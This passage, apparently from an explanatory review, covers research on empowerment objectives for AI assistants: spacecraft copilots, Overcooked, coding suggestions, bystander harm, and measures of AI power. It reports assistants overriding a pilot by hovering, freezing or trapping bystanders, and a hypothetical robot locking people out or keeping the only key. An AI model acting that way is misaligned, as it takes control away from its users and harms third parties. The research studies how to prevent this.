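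Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. They gave one copilot a bonus for states from which random actions led to widely spread final positions, as a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions.

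In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used the person's realised information instead of their capacity. They tested their assistant with a simulated partner in Overcooked, a cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. Their assistant also had the highest score in two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

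Myers and colleagues prove that a high score guarantees a person some reward on average. This guarantee, like one from Ji and colleagues, assumes that any state could turn out to be the valuable one, so it doesn't cover the useless switches.

The same research group later applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They trained the assistant to continue a program only as far as the next text was predictable. It writes the routine parts, so more of what the programmer types is a real decision. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred it to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

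The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The study shows that an assistant based on the idea can be pleasant to use, but it didn't measure empowerment, so it doesn't show that the assistant leaves people with more power.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options can take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and boxes. They measured how much information the bystander's actions gave about the state three steps later. They compared this with the same measurement when the assistant acted at random, so their measure combines an empowerment score with a baseline. The table shows how often the bystander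 lost power in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with that goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it allowed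 for such movements and had less reason to stop them.

By the paper's definition, any fall in the bystander's score counts as disempowerment, however small, so the rates don't show how much bystanders lost. The results also depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that acts at random. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have freed them by moving the box by accident. With no assistant as the baseline, leaving the box alone would not have counted as a loss.

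Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's score in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each can do.

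### People want more than options

Myers and colleagues raise a more basic objection to empowerment as a goal for assistants, which is that many of the things people value most involve giving up options. A couple who have a child can choose from fewer holidays, but few people would want an assistant that discourages people from having children. Someone with four job offers has 2 bits of choice until they accept one, and an assistant that maximised this number would keep them from ever accepting. The hovering spacecraft experiment shows the same problem.

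Having the assistant look further ahead would help with some choices, but not all. A spacecraft pilot who never lands will eventually run out of fuel, and a person who never takes a job will run out of money, so over a long enough horizon, committing to something may preserve more options than waiting. But a long horizon can also make the assistant too cautious, because saved money can always buy more options later than money spent today. And some people would still want a child even if they knew it would leave them with fewer options for the rest of their lives.

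Heitzig and Potham's metric deals with part of the objection. A copilot who never lets the pilot land lowers the pilot's power, because the pilot can't attain the goal of landing. But the metric gives every goal on the list the same weight, so a robot could raise a person's score by making two minor goals attainable and their one great ambition impossible. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly, but it would then face some of the same risk of guessing wrong that Du and colleagues were trying to avoid.

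### What follows for the power of AI

The chain of inequalities applies to an AI system as well as to a person. If a system could attain any of 1,000 mutually exclusive goals with certainty, its capacity must be at least 9.97 bits, so a low capacity rules out that kind of versatility. It doesn't rule out the ability to achieve one dangerous goal, as System B and the burning warehouse show. Nor does a high capacity show that a system can achieve its goals. The controller with 1,023 lamp colours has 10 bits of capacity, but it would fail every time it needed to half-open the gate of the dam.

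An AI's capacity is also a poor measure of how much power people have left. Suppose a robot and a person can each reach four rooms, and the robot finds the key to a door with four more rooms behind it. The robot can now reach eight rooms, so its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. If it leaves the door open, the person's empowerment rises to 3 bits too. If it locks the door behind it, the person stays at 2 bits, and if it locks the person in a single room, they fall to 0. The robot has 3 bits in all three cases. To find out whether people have lost power, we have to measure their power separately.

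Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether an AI that gains power is a problem if people gain power along with it. The answer depends partly on whether people could keep their gains without the AI's cooperation. When the robot leaves the door open, the person can reach all eight rooms, and Heitzig and Potham's metric counts all eight in full because it assumes that the robot will follow its current policy. But the robot still has the only key, so the person can't guarantee access to the new rooms. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, or even try to minimise human power. In this example, that would give it a reason to hand over the key.
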